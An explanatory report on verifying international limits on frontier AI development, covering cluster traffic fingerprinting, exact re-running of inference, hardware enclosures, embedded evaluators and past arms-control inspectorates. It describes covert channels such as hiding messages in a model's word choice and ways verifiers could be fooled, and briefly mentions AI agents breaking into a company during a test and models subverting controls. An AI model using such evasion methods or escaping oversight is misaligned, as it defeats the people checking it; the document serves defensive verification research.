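Some proposals would restrict both computation and research on better algorithms. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) considers how governments could check compliance with the research restrictions. Scher cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing capacity than eight H100s, or roughly 10²¹ operations in total. Eight H100s could perform that many operations in under four days, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

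Other features of AI research make it easier to monitor. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers need more chips to find out which are worth using. Few people have the skills to advance the frontier. Scher roughly estimates tens of thousands, although the number ranges from thousands to tens of millions depending on who is counted.

Scher lists 28 mechanisms, a few of which are only loosely verification. Known AI companies could register sensitive research plans in advance and have AI systems screen their code for forbidden work. Auditors could work inside the companies full time, as government inspectors have done at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. Several employees from different divisions could sign regular statements that no forbidden research was under way. Governments would depend on informants, intelligence, search warrants and sting operations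 to find secret projects.

Many of these measures would intrude on people's work far more than counting chips would. They also need a clear definition of forbidden research, which Scher deliberately leaves open. A reviewer can't flag a "novel" training method without knowing how different it has to be from existing ones.

Even imperfect enforcement might help, because most companies and researchers obey the law and investors avoid illegal projects. Scher guesses that a ban would reduce effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. Suppose again that better algorithms halve the computation needed each year. After five years, 10,000 chips could match the original reference run in about 45 days. If research effort fell to a tenth and progress slowed in proportion, matching it would still take about 2.8 years.

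That calculation assumes people do the research. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of it, perhaps all, by the time an agreement takes effect. Governments could monitor AI systems more closely than they could ethically monitor people, and running many AI systems as researchers would require chips that a verifier might already be watching. But AI systems can be copied, and small ones run on consumer hardware. A secret project that used AI systems for research would also have fewer employees who might report it.

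## Prototypes and tests of AI verification tools

Many of the devices these engineering studies rely on do not exist yet. Most tests so far have covered single components on a small number of chips.

### Fingerprinting a cluster's traffic

A developer that does forbidden work in a monitored data centre still has to get the results out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that would use short codes called hashes to fingerprint everything entering and leaving a cluster, so that the owner could later be required to account for any of it.

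The difficulty is deciding who makes the gateway, because either side could hide circuits in a chip that the other could not find. The design therefore uses some devices that only the owner trusts and others that only the verifier trusts. Optical splitters, which are pieces of fused glass fibre that copy a light signal, let each side watch what the other's devices send. The process has five steps:

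1. The owner's device and the verifier's device each choose a random number, lock in the choice, and then reveal it. The gateway combines the two numbers, so neither side can control the result.
2. The gateway uses these numbers to overwrite parts of each data packet that the sender could otherwise choose freely. A sender that chose between port 5000 and port 5001 for each connection could signal one bit a time, or about 10 megabytes a day at 1,000 connections a second.
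3. The gateway holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing cannot carry a message.
4. A device that the verifier trusts hashes the contents of the packets in groups and sends the hashes to the verifier.
5. The owner receives a copy of that signal through a splitter, computes the same hashes from its own data, and confirms that nothing else has left.

The owner keeps the original data and must produce any part of it on demand. Each hash must cover a large enough group of tokens (words or parts of words), because a verifier could otherwise hash every likely short phrase and look for matches. The team calculates that one specialised chip could crack phrases of up to about seven tokens in a month, and suggests covering at least ten with each hash.

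This design has not been built, so there are no measured error rates. The team simulated it in software at about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, about 2,500 times as fast. Other engineers have built equipment that cleans packets at 100 gigabits a second, and the German stock exchange uses similar taps, as Cankaya notes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*. Speed is therefore probably not the main obstacle. However, the stock exchange does not have to secure its taps against a hostile government that owns the building.

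The team expects the largest leak to come through the model's own answers. An owner could hide a message in the choice of words, as long as the model might plausibly have chosen each of them. The team estimates that about 0.1 bits per token would get past the best statistical checks. If 200,000 chips each produced 2,000 tokens a second, the leak would reach 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case, in which every chip is fully busy and the owner controls every answer. Faked hardware failures would carry only about 1,000 bits a day.

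Storage looks affordable, since even with very inefficient record-keeping, the owner of a 100,000-chip cluster would need about €22.5 million of disks for a year's data, which the team estimates is less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. It is harder to ensure that data can leave the cluster only through the gateway, because radio signals, power lines and even heat can carry information. The design relies on physical security to block those channels, and it does not stop secret computation inside the cluster.

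### Sampling the records

A verifier cannot tell from a list of hashes alone whether anyone broke a rule. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (2026), a working draft by Naci Cankaya, the first author of the gateway paper, describes how a verifier could use such a list. It proposes recording everything and then checking a random sample.

The verifier picks some hashes and sends them through a one-way optical link to a sealed room inside the data centre. The owner supplies the original data, which must match the hashes. At least three sets of computers then re-run the declared work and check whether the agreement allowed it. The owner, the verifier and a third party each trust a different set. If all the sets produce the same result, both sides receive the same short verdict from the room.

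AI chips are too complex for either side to trust fully, so each side would pair a fast, untrusted machine with a simple computer that it trusts. The simple computer would send the inputs to the fast machine but withhold the answer that the owner recorded, so the fast machine couldn't fake a match.

The owner's secrets stay in the building, but the verifier's computers in the sealed room handle them directly. One of these computers could be programmed to disagree with the others, leaking a bit of information each time, so the parties would have to agree on how many such faults to tolerate.

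As with repeated training intervals, a small sample is enough. If 0.1% of records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of including at least one false record, whatever the size of the data centre. At a site with 100,000 chips, 0.1% of the computing is the work of 100 chips, which could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations in a year. That is close to the ceiling in the draft treaty on superintelligence, so 3,200 checks a year would probably expose a violation hidden in false records.

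False alarms are a bigger problem. If an honest record fails to match once in 10,000 re-runs, a verifier that makes 3,200 checks a day at each site would get a false alarm at each one about every three days. One critic of the draft argues that a party could cheat at a low level while the verifier got used to dismissing alarms. Cankaya accepts that the parties need a procedure for telling faults from cheating, but has not yet designed one. Another commenter points out that the draft considers only cheating by humans. A misaligned AI system could do harm through permitted channels, and re-running its work would confirm only that the records were accurate.

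### Why chips disagree

Re-running works best if the new result always matches an honest record exactly. This is difficult because computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps only three significant digits rounds 1,004 to 1,000, so adding 4 to 1,000 twice still gives 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it then adds 8 to 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

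An AI chip divides each large sum among many small circuits. The order of addition can slightly change the result, and it depends on the type of chip, the software version and how many requests the chip is handling together (the batch size). When two words are almost equally likely, this small difference can decide which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then diverge. A verifier that accepts near matches leaves room for hidden messages, like the 0.1 bits per token above.

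### Tests on inference

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) tested whether a verifier could reproduce the rounding exactly, using openly available models, rented Nvidia chips and standard software. Repeated runs matched bit for bit, even on different chips of the same type, when the software, the model, the way the work was split and the batch size also stayed the same. The exceptions were some compressed models whose software lets parallel processes add to the same total in an unpredictable order.

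Cankaya then wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding of four types of Nvidia chip. In a test on Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters, the program reproduced every intermediate value compared, including 71 million in one part of the model. A verifier could therefore check work without owning the same chips, as long as the chips' owner recorded the settings. Only one of these settings, the batch size, changes from moment to moment.

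The hardware requirement also looks manageable. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, Cankaya's figures imply that re-running 3,200 typical requests a day would take about 30 server processors. This estimate includes a tenfold allowance for imitating the chips, which is a guess that Cankaya gives as a minimum.

These are the most precise results so far, but they come from one researcher and a small model. Cankaya reports no attempt by outsiders to defeat the method. Most frontier models use a different design, in which each token passes through only some parts of the model. Several such models gave repeatable results in Cankaya's tests, but the imitation program does not yet cover them. The program also covers only Nvidia chips, while an agreement with China would have to cover Huawei's.

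Developers could instead write software that gives the same result whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, did this in 2025, but its software ran about 20% slower. DeepSeek claims that its V4 model loses very little speed this way. However, the output would no longer show how many requests a chip was handling, which could help an owner hide extra ones.

A third approach, the zero-knowledge proof, lets the owner prove mathematically that a certain model produced a certain output, without re-running the model or revealing it. According to Cankaya's system overview, zkLLM took 803 seconds on one A100, an older Nvidia chip, to prove a single pass over 2,048 tokens by a model with 13 billion parameters. The pass itself should take well under a second. Proving only a sample of passes makes this slowness less of a problem, because 100 chips could produce about 11,000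 such proofs a day. But these proofs use whole numbers and do not yet reproduce the rounding of AI chips, so their results differ slightly from what the chips produced.

### Tests on training

Work on verifying training began earlier but has advanced less. In 2023 Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed a proof of training data, in which a developer gives the verifier its data, its code and copies of the model saved during training. A model tends to do slightly better on text it has just learned from, so the verifier can test whether the declared data fit the saved copies without repeating the whole run. In experiments on small language models, the method detected a range of attempts to cheat, including every known attack on an earlier scheme.

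Later tests have concentrated on inference. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers in May 2026, still lists training as a direction for future work. Tapping the traffic costs more during training because the chips exchange much more data. Some standard training software also contains race conditions that make results unrepeatable. Cankaya expects this problem to be solvable, because replacements exist and developers increasingly prefer them for their own reasons. However, Cankaya has tested only inference.

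Cankaya suggests verifying inference first, and auditing finished models until checks on training are ready. This would suit an agreement that banned large training runs better than one that allowed some of them. An owner that can show inference took up all its chips' time has also shown that the chips did no training. If some training is legal, the verifier has to establish what kind of training the chips did.

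Accounting for all of a chip's time requires ruling out programs that never send anything through a tap. One method is to overwrite the chips' memory with random data, then ask for randomly chosen pieces of that data to confirm that the memory is full. After first experiments on H200s, the engineering firm Amodo estimated in *Memory Wipes* that wiping a newer GB200 system would take about 24 hours, mostly because its disks are slow. Skipping the disks would cut this to about 43 minutes, but a model could then be hidden on them.

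### Location checks and enclosures

Exact re-running is of little use if the owner can move chips to an unmonitored building or rewire them. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software to show which country its chips were in and had demonstrated it privately. A private demonstration by the manufacturer is weak evidence that the software would work against an owner trying to fake a chip's location. Lucid Computing, a startup that develops verification tools, has set a target of detecting when someone moves a chip without permission, and plans to test whether its system can do so.

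Tamper-evident enclosures would show whether someone had opened a device. Cankaya doubts that seals or enclosures alone will give full assurance against a capable government in the near future, and would add guards, cameras and random inspections. Armed forces and intelligence agencies already use shielded rooms that block almost all stray signals, but workers assemble and test many of the parts by hand. AI data centres would need cheaper shielding that manufacturers could mass-produce. This shielding could let more signals escape than the existing rooms do, because limiting hidden signals to a few thousand bits a second would make smuggling out a model very slow.

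At the workshop in May, Shahin Tajik of Worcester Polytechnic Institute presented ways to detect tampering from the physical properties of the hardware. According to FAR.AI's account, confidential computing, the attestation feature in some chips, offers limited protection against a skilled attacker who can handle the chip, so it also needs defences such as enclosures. In 2025 outside researchers published several successful attacks of this kind, including TEE.fail.

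### Pilots that combine several tools

Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a demonstration of confidential computing by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic. They inspected a piece of code together, then ran it on private data from more than one organisation. Each could see the result without seeing the others' data. Harack thinks this approach could already be used at scale on commercial models, but would not rely on it if the United States or China tried hard to break it.

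FAR.AI is more cautious about scale and considers current confidential computing typically unsuitable for the largest models, which take up several terabytes of memory. The two views are compatible if an auditor wants to run a limited test on private data, but not if every answer from a frontier model needs an attestation.

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot closer to Cankaya's scheme. The firm is connecting network taps to a rack of H200s and re-running samples with DiFR, a statistical method that tolerates small numerical differences. The pilot has not yet given results.

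Lucid Computing's test bed is the only one of these pilots with an independent attacker from the start. *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes two servers with eight H100s each, inside a government-funded research institute that runs real workloads on its clusters. The system must establish where the chips are, how the owner uses them and which model they have loaded. The institute's team will choose the attacks without showing Lucid the plan, and Lucid has agreed that the results will be published even if they are bad. The attacks include forged attestations, false power readings, hidden network routes and physical tampering. Lucid also aims to estimate computation from power use to within 10%.

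The reference training run would need 145,000 chips, about 9,000 times as many as these 16. Lucid acknowledges that nobody has worked out how to scale from two servers to 100,000 chips, and that its system would not be good enough for a treaty.

| Tool | Scale of test | Attack by outsiders | Main gap before use in a large data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprinting gateway | Software simulation by its designers | None | Nobody has built the device |
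| Exact re-running of inference | One small model, four types of Nvidia chip | None reported | Larger models, other makers' chips, training |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Model with 13 billion parameters on one chip | None reported | Slow, and does not match chips' rounding |
| Confidential computing | Demonstration by three organisations | None reported on the demonstration; successful attacks on the chip feature in 2025 | Weak against a state that holds the chips |
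| Taps with statistical re-running | One rack of H200s, in progress | None reported | No results yet |
| Lucid's combined system | Sixteen H100s, in progress | Planned | Scaling up, secure installation |

### Timetables and money

The developers' estimates cover different amounts of work. Cankaya and colleagues expect a gateway demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The demonstration could use one AI server, the gateway and one server for checking. Lucid allows 18 months to build its system and have it tested by attackers. Harack expects a more complete set of tools to need a few years of research, engineering and policymaking. Even if a gateway demonstration succeeded next year, states might not yet be able to verify a treaty.

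Cankaya's system overview sets a much faster installation target of weeks or months once the tools exist. It also calls for installation to add less than 10%, ideally less than 1%, to the cost of the hardware. No pilot has yet shown that anyone can meet these design requirements.

Amodo has graded the field's progress, and Lucid reports that the algorithms are well ahead of everything else. Amodo graded the security of the re-running servers, the installation of taps and physical security as behind schedule, and attacks on re-running systems had not started. Lucid has an interest in stressing this gap because its project is meant to fill it, but none of the other pilots has reported an attack by outsiders, which supports its point.

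Lucid Computing has not published a budget for its test bed. In May, FAR.AI listed openings that included quick-turnaround research grants, a week-long summer hackathon, an incubator for people who want to found or join organisations in the field, and a $10,000 payment for winning proposals. Lucid also offers researchers free use of a cabinet in a Californian data centre, but its *AI Infrastructure Field Guide* does not guarantee that the cabinet will contain any AI chips.

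None of these tests has involved two rival governments. The closest is the OpenMined demonstration, in which a British government body worked with a willing American company. Amodo mentions as a model the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites when two treaties limiting the size of such tests were not yet ratified.

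## Who has done the verifying, and who could for AI

Even a network tap that worked perfectly would need someone to install it, read it and announce if a party had cheated. Governments have tried four arrangements for this work: inspecting each other, setting up global agencies, sharing a small agency between two states, and sending a mission on the orders of the UN Security Council.

| Body | Who appoints and pays the inspectors | Where inspectors may go | Who declares a breach |
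|---|---|---|---|
| INF and New START treaties | Each government appoints and pays its own | Declared sites, up to a yearly quota, and one missile factory gate in each country (INF) | Each government, for itself |
| IAEA (nuclear) | The agency, from members' dues | Declared sites, and other places in states that accept stronger rules | A board of 35 states, which reports to the Security Council |
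| OPCW (chemical) | The agency, from members' dues and charges to states destroying weapons | Declared sites, or any site if another member demands it | The member states |
| ABACC (Brazil and Argentina) | The two governments, which pay half each | Nuclear sites in both countries | Either government, after the agency reports |
| UNSCOM (Iraq, 1991–99) | Mostly governments, which lent their own experts | Anywhere in Iraq | The Security Council |

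### Rivals inspecting each other

Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each drew up a list of inspectors, and each could reject individuals on the other's list. American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk and checked what left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. By June 1991, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles while inspectors from the other side watched.

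The ban on these missiles was permanent, but the right to inspect ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile. Russia denied it, and inspectors could no longer check. American intelligence had apparently found the missile, but other governments had to rely on the American account. NATO's members did not jointly endorse the accusation until December 2018, and the United States left the treaty the next year.

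New START allowed each side 18 short-notice inspections a year. The two sides carried out 328 before the pandemic stopped them in March 2020. Russia refused to resume them in August 2022, suspended its participation in February 2023, and let no inspectors in before the treaty expired in February 2026. The inspections had worked well for nine years, and they ended because of the pandemic and the war in Ukraine rather than because inspectors had found a violation.

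### What the IAEA missed in Iraq

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and later declared its research reactors and their fuel. IAEA inspectors visited the main site, Tuwaitha, about twice a year and found the declared fuel in place. They had no practical way to examine the rest of the site, where Iraqi scientists were working on enrichment in nearby buildings. Iraq was also building large enrichment plants elsewhere. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash programme to take enriched uranium from the inspected fuel and make a bomb before the agency noticed, but the Gulf War interrupted the work.

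The IAEA found Iraq's enrichment programme only after the country's defeat, when the Security Council gave inspectors far wider rights and American intelligence told them where to look. In June 1991, inspectors photographed trucks carrying enrichment equipment away from a military base while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots.

The agency's inspectors had followed their rules, which required them to check declared material. In 1992 its board confirmed that they could demand special inspections of undeclared places, and it told states to report new nuclear facilities at the design stage. The agency also began to use satellite images, intelligence from member states, and dust samples that can reveal traces of enriched uranium. In 1997 it adopted the Additional Protocol, under which inspectors can visit many undeclared places on 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site.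 More than 140 states have brought a protocol into force, but each state chooses whether to accept one.

The new methods helped expose North Korea's false declaration, but the IAEA has not demanded a special inspection from an unwilling state since North Korea refused one in 1993.

### The chemical inspection that nobody has requested

The OPCW has overseen a larger verified disarmament than any other agency. Its inspectors watched states destroy more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons, and the United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023.

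The Chemical Weapons Convention also addresses undeclared weapons by letting any member demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its 41 members vote to do so within 12 hours. The host must give inspectors some access to the site within 108 hours of their arrival in the country, but it may shield unrelated secrets.

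In almost thirty years, no state has requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, even though the United States has publicly accused several members of breaking it. A state that requests one has to make a formal accusation, probably reveal some of its intelligence, and risk a search that finds nothing because the host has cleaned up. The host may then demand an inspection in return. The unused right may still deter cheating, but nobody can measure how much. Every year without a request also makes the first one look more hostile. An AI agreement could avoid some of this by giving each side a yearly quota of inspections that need no accusation, as New START did.

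Syria exposed the convention's weakness. It joined in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Inspectors doubted from early on that its declaration was complete. In 2017 the Syrian air force attacked a town with sarin, a nerve agent Syria was supposed to have surrendered. The member states did not suspend Syria's voting rights until 2021. After the Assad government fell, the OPCW said there might be more than a hundred sites to examine in Syria, compared with the 26 that government had declared.

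### Brazil and Argentina

Brazil and Argentina both built enrichment plants outside international inspection in the 1970s and 1980s, and each suspected the other of wanting a bomb. In 1991 they created ABACC, a joint agency in Rio de Janeiro through which each country's inspectors check the other's sites. A commission of two members from each country oversees the work. Most inspectors keep their jobs in their own country's nuclear industry and work for ABACC when it calls on them, so a very small agency has plenty of expertise.

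ABACC helped to replace suspicion between Argentina and Brazil with routine inspections, but it started under favorable conditions. Both countries had recently returned to civilian rule, their presidents had already exchanged visits to secret plants, and neither was winning a nuclear race. ABACC has never declared a breach, so nobody knows whether it would. The IAEA inspects the sites too and reaches its own conclusions, because other governments worried that two friendly states might overlook each other's violations. When Brazil hid the centrifuges at its Resende plant behind panels in 2004, ABACC accepted the panels, but the IAEA pressed for a better view of the pipes and valves before it agreed to a compromise.

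### The mission to Iraq

UNSCOM had the widest access of any of these bodies because Iraq had lost a war and the Security Council kept sanctions in place until Iraq disarmed. UNSCOM oversaw the destruction of 48 long-range missiles and about 690 tonnes of chemical agents. It also uncovered a biological weapons programme by adding up Iraq's purchases of the nutrients used to grow bacteria. Iraq had imported nearly 40 tonnes, but its hospitals needed only about 200 kg a year. When confronted with this gap, Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had produced biological agents.

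UNSCOM borrowed most of its experts from a few Western governments, which generally kept paying them. It had little choice, because few people outside those governments knew how to find a hidden missile programme. Iraq had for years accused the inspectors of spying. Early in 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi security forces, which made the accusation much harder to dismiss. The inspectors had already left Iraq, just before American and British air strikes, and they never returned under UNSCOM.

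The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new body, UNMOVIC, whose staff were UN employees paid from Iraq's oil revenue. It made more than 700 inspections between November 2002 and March 2003 and found no stocks of banned weapons. The IAEA publicly told the Security Council that documents about an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were forgeries. The United States and Britain still invaded, and both bodies' findings turned out to be largely right.

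### Five tests of independence

These records suggest five questions about an inspecting body: who appoints its inspectors, who pays them, where they can go, whether they have expertise of their own, and whether they can publish what they find. Access and expertise mostly determine whether inspectors find a breach, while the other three factors affect whether anyone believes them.

A body can do well on some of these criteria and still fail. In 1990 the IAEA had its own staff and budget but narrow access. UNSCOM had excellent access and expertise but depended on governments that wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Letting the inspected party influence appointments can also weaken inspections, even without bribery. In 2023 Iran used its right to reject inspectors to bar several of the IAEA's most experienced ones.

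Inspectorates have trouble keeping expertise. The OPCW generally limits its staff to seven years to prevent anyone from becoming too settled, so it regularly loses people who can recognize a disguised chemical plant. Nuclear and chemical inspectors can at least learn much of their trade in government laboratories, but most people who know how to train a frontier AI model work for the companies that an inspector would have to check.

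### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI companies have themselves begun to admit outsiders. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, cited this attack when he proposed that every frontier company should admit embedded evaluators. The evaluators would have continuing access like an employee's, check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, and report incidents. They would examine how models are trained as well as the finished models. Amodei called this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

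Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators employee-like access. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

Anthropic first chose Accenture, a consulting firm. In October it added METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks. Six METR employees now have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. SecureBio has less access and needs permission to publish.

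METR's task is to assess risks and safety practices. Its access is probably the best any outsider has had, but it would not be enough to verify a compute limit, because the number of operations in a training run depends on the model's size and design, and Anthropic keeps the architecture off limits.

OpenAI announced four assessors in November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to test whether its models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* covers six weeks spent reviewing OpenAI's own tests. METR will examine the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire, a firm that studies the inner workings of models, will analyse models during training.

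OpenAI's terms for Apollo are tighter than Anthropic's for METR. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo to protect security or intellectual property, and chooses which employees Apollo may speak to. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a further condition that Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. OpenAI can also ask for redactions, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may say publicly when OpenAI has declined to confirm something and how a redaction affects its conclusions. Mowshowitz thinks the assessors are good choices but that the arrangement falls short of what Altman promised. That seems right, since employees do not usually need approval for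 each colleague they talk to.

### How far the evaluators depend on the companies

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that independent evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is too large to need Anthropic's fees, but Anthropic pays it directly and the two run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that no one who does other significant business with a laboratory should assess it. Goodfire would have trouble passing a similar test, because the main audience for its work is OpenAI's own researchers.

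Non-profits that raise their own money avoid that conflict, but the companies still choose them and can decline to renew the arrangement. Banks are a weaker comparison here than they seem because, although they often pay for their own supervision through fees, a regulator picks the examiners. When American banks could choose between regulators, some chose the more lenient one. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, switched to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007, less than a year before it had to sell itself. Congress later abolished that office.

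There are also few evaluators. A security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* says six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory and will use most of their capacity keeping up with its documents. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack supports this view. Three outside researchers had six days on site and so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones, one of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later said these agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

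Employees may also hesitate to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One of the two says former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

The evaluators have still produced findings that the companies might have preferred to avoid. METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and expected the company to revise the public version in line with the review. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. An inspecting body under a treaty would do well to copy this statement, because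 it lets readers judge how much a redaction matters without revealing the secret.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) now calls for a law and lists embedded evaluators among five principles for it. The evaluators would judge independently whether a company's safety practices and risk controls were adequate, according to Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate*. A law could stop a company from ending the evaluators' access when it became inconvenient, but it would help less if the company still chose them.

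### China's regulators

In China the state does the checking, mainly when a product reaches the public. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst interviewed by The Indian Express, explains that a company offering a generative AI service may have to file it with regulators and pass a security assessment before launch. Regulators can inspect the service's training data and algorithms. China's latest safety framework mentions models that deceive evaluators or escape test environments, and recommends that developers check safety during training, but it is only guidance. No rule provides for independent outsiders to be stationed inside a laboratory.

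Chinese regulators therefore have a legal right of access that METR lacks, and companies cannot choose their regulator. But that right depends on the company providing a service to the public. A model that a developer kept for its own use would seem to fall outside the rules, and publishing a model's parameters for anyone to download may not count as providing a service. Both are serious gaps for an agreement on training. A foreign government would also have no more reason to trust a Chinese regulator's findings about a Chinese company than Beijing would have to trust METR's findings about Anthropic.

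### The candidates for an AI agreement

No existing body could verify an international limit on AI development. The table shows how the main candidates do on the five tests. The first two do not exist, so their entries are guesses based on comparable bodies.

| | Appointment | Money | Access | Expertise | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US–China secretariat** | Half by each government | Half each | Declared sites, while relations last | Strong, borrowed from both countries | Either side could block a joint finding |
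| **New international agency** | Its own director | Members' dues | Whatever the treaty grants | Weak at first | Reports to member states |
| **National AI institutes** | Their own government | Taxes | Mostly voluntary, and mainly at home | Good | Limited by official secrecy |
| **Private evaluators** | The company, so far | Donations or the company | Whatever the company grants | Good, but few people | Subject to redaction |

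The US–China secretariat that Daley proposed for his pact would resemble ABACC but lack the conditions that made ABACC easy. The two governments still see themselves as competitors, and with two commissioners from each side, votes could split evenly on every accusation. Inspectors would also need to know how frontier models are built, so many would come from companies that compete with the ones they inspect.

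The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a lighter job for an international agency. Developers would notify their own government or the agency before training a highly capable model, and companies that rent out chips would check for this notice before renting to a developer. This would need few inspectors, but a government with its own chips could train a model without giving notice. The Board also accepts that the parties may not find a third party they all trust, and considers this a reason to build checks into hardware or to run sensitive computations in data centres that the parties build and guard together. Someone would still have to read the results and decide whether they amounted to a breach.

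National institutes have the most relevant experience among public bodies. In 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and reported that users could trick it into giving answers it should have refused, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. But the two countries are allies, they tested only one model, and the developer consented. An institute is better suited to keeping its own country's records within a larger system, as states already do under the IAEA. Each state keeps accounts of its nuclear material, and the agency tests them. An American institute and a Chinese regulator could each collect records of chips and training runs for outside inspectors to check.

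### Rivals or a neutral agency

A rival state has a stronger motive than a neutral agency to find a violation, and it can act on secret intelligence without persuading a board. It also has a motive to exaggerate what it finds and to spy. A neutral agency has less reason to do either, but its staff may avoid accusing a powerful member on evidence that might be wrong.

Each is therefore believable about different things. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a country is cheating. A rival inspector would accuse it 90% of the time if it were guilty and 30% of the time if it were innocent. A cautious neutral agency would accuse it 60% of the time if it were guilty and 2% if it were innocent. After an accusation, the chance of guilt is

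(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 25%

if the rival made it, and about 77% if the agency did. If there is no accusation, the chance of guilt falls to about 1.6% when the rival was looking and 4.3% when the agency was. These figures are invented, but they fit the history fairly well. American accusations about the Russian missile took years to convince allies, whereas the IAEA's quiet reports on Iraq before 1991 reassured people who should have been worried.

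This favours using both rival states and a permanent agency. Rivals would take part in the inspections and share their intelligence, while the agency, with its own staff, would report the findings. The Brazilian and Argentine system has two layers of this kind. The agency would have to receive intelligence from the rivals without passing any back, which UNSCOM failed to do. It could show foreign inspectors only the final result of a sealed test and send its own staff to examine anything more revealing.

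Such an agency would take time to build. The OPCW's founders prepared for four years before its first inspection. Inspectors were in Iraq six weeks after the Security Council ordered inspections, because governments lent their existing experts. If an AI agreement came suddenly, its first inspectors would probably also be on loan, from national institutes, evaluators such as METR, and the AI companies themselves. Negotiators could limit the harm from relying on borrowed staff by setting a date in the agreement by which the agency must have its own. In Iraq, the United Nations made that change only after the spying had come out.

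## Companies, smugglers and other non-state actors

Most of what inspectors would examine belongs to companies, which do not sign treaties. International law generally holds a state responsible for a private firm's conduct only if the state directed it, adopted it as its own, or neglected a duty to prevent it. An AI treaty would therefore have to explicitly give governments a duty to prevent prohibited conduct by companies, and each government would have to impose matching obligations on developers, chip sellers and cloud companies through its own laws. Earlier weapons agreements worked the same way, with uneven results.

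### How weapons agreements reach private firms

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires every member to criminalize the activities it forbids, both for anyone on the member's territory and for its citizens abroad. Each member must also set up a national authority, which collects declarations from chemical companies and deals with inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

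Many members took years to pass the necessary laws. The United States ratified the convention in April 1997 but did not pass its implementing law until October 1998, and inspectors did not enter American chemical companies' plants until 2000. The law also lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. By the early 2020s, roughly three in five of the 193 members had reported laws to the OPCW that covered all the basic requirements, and about 35 had reported none. Most of those 35 have small chemical industries, so their lack of laws matters less for production than for smuggling, because a trafficker can choose to work from a country without such a law.

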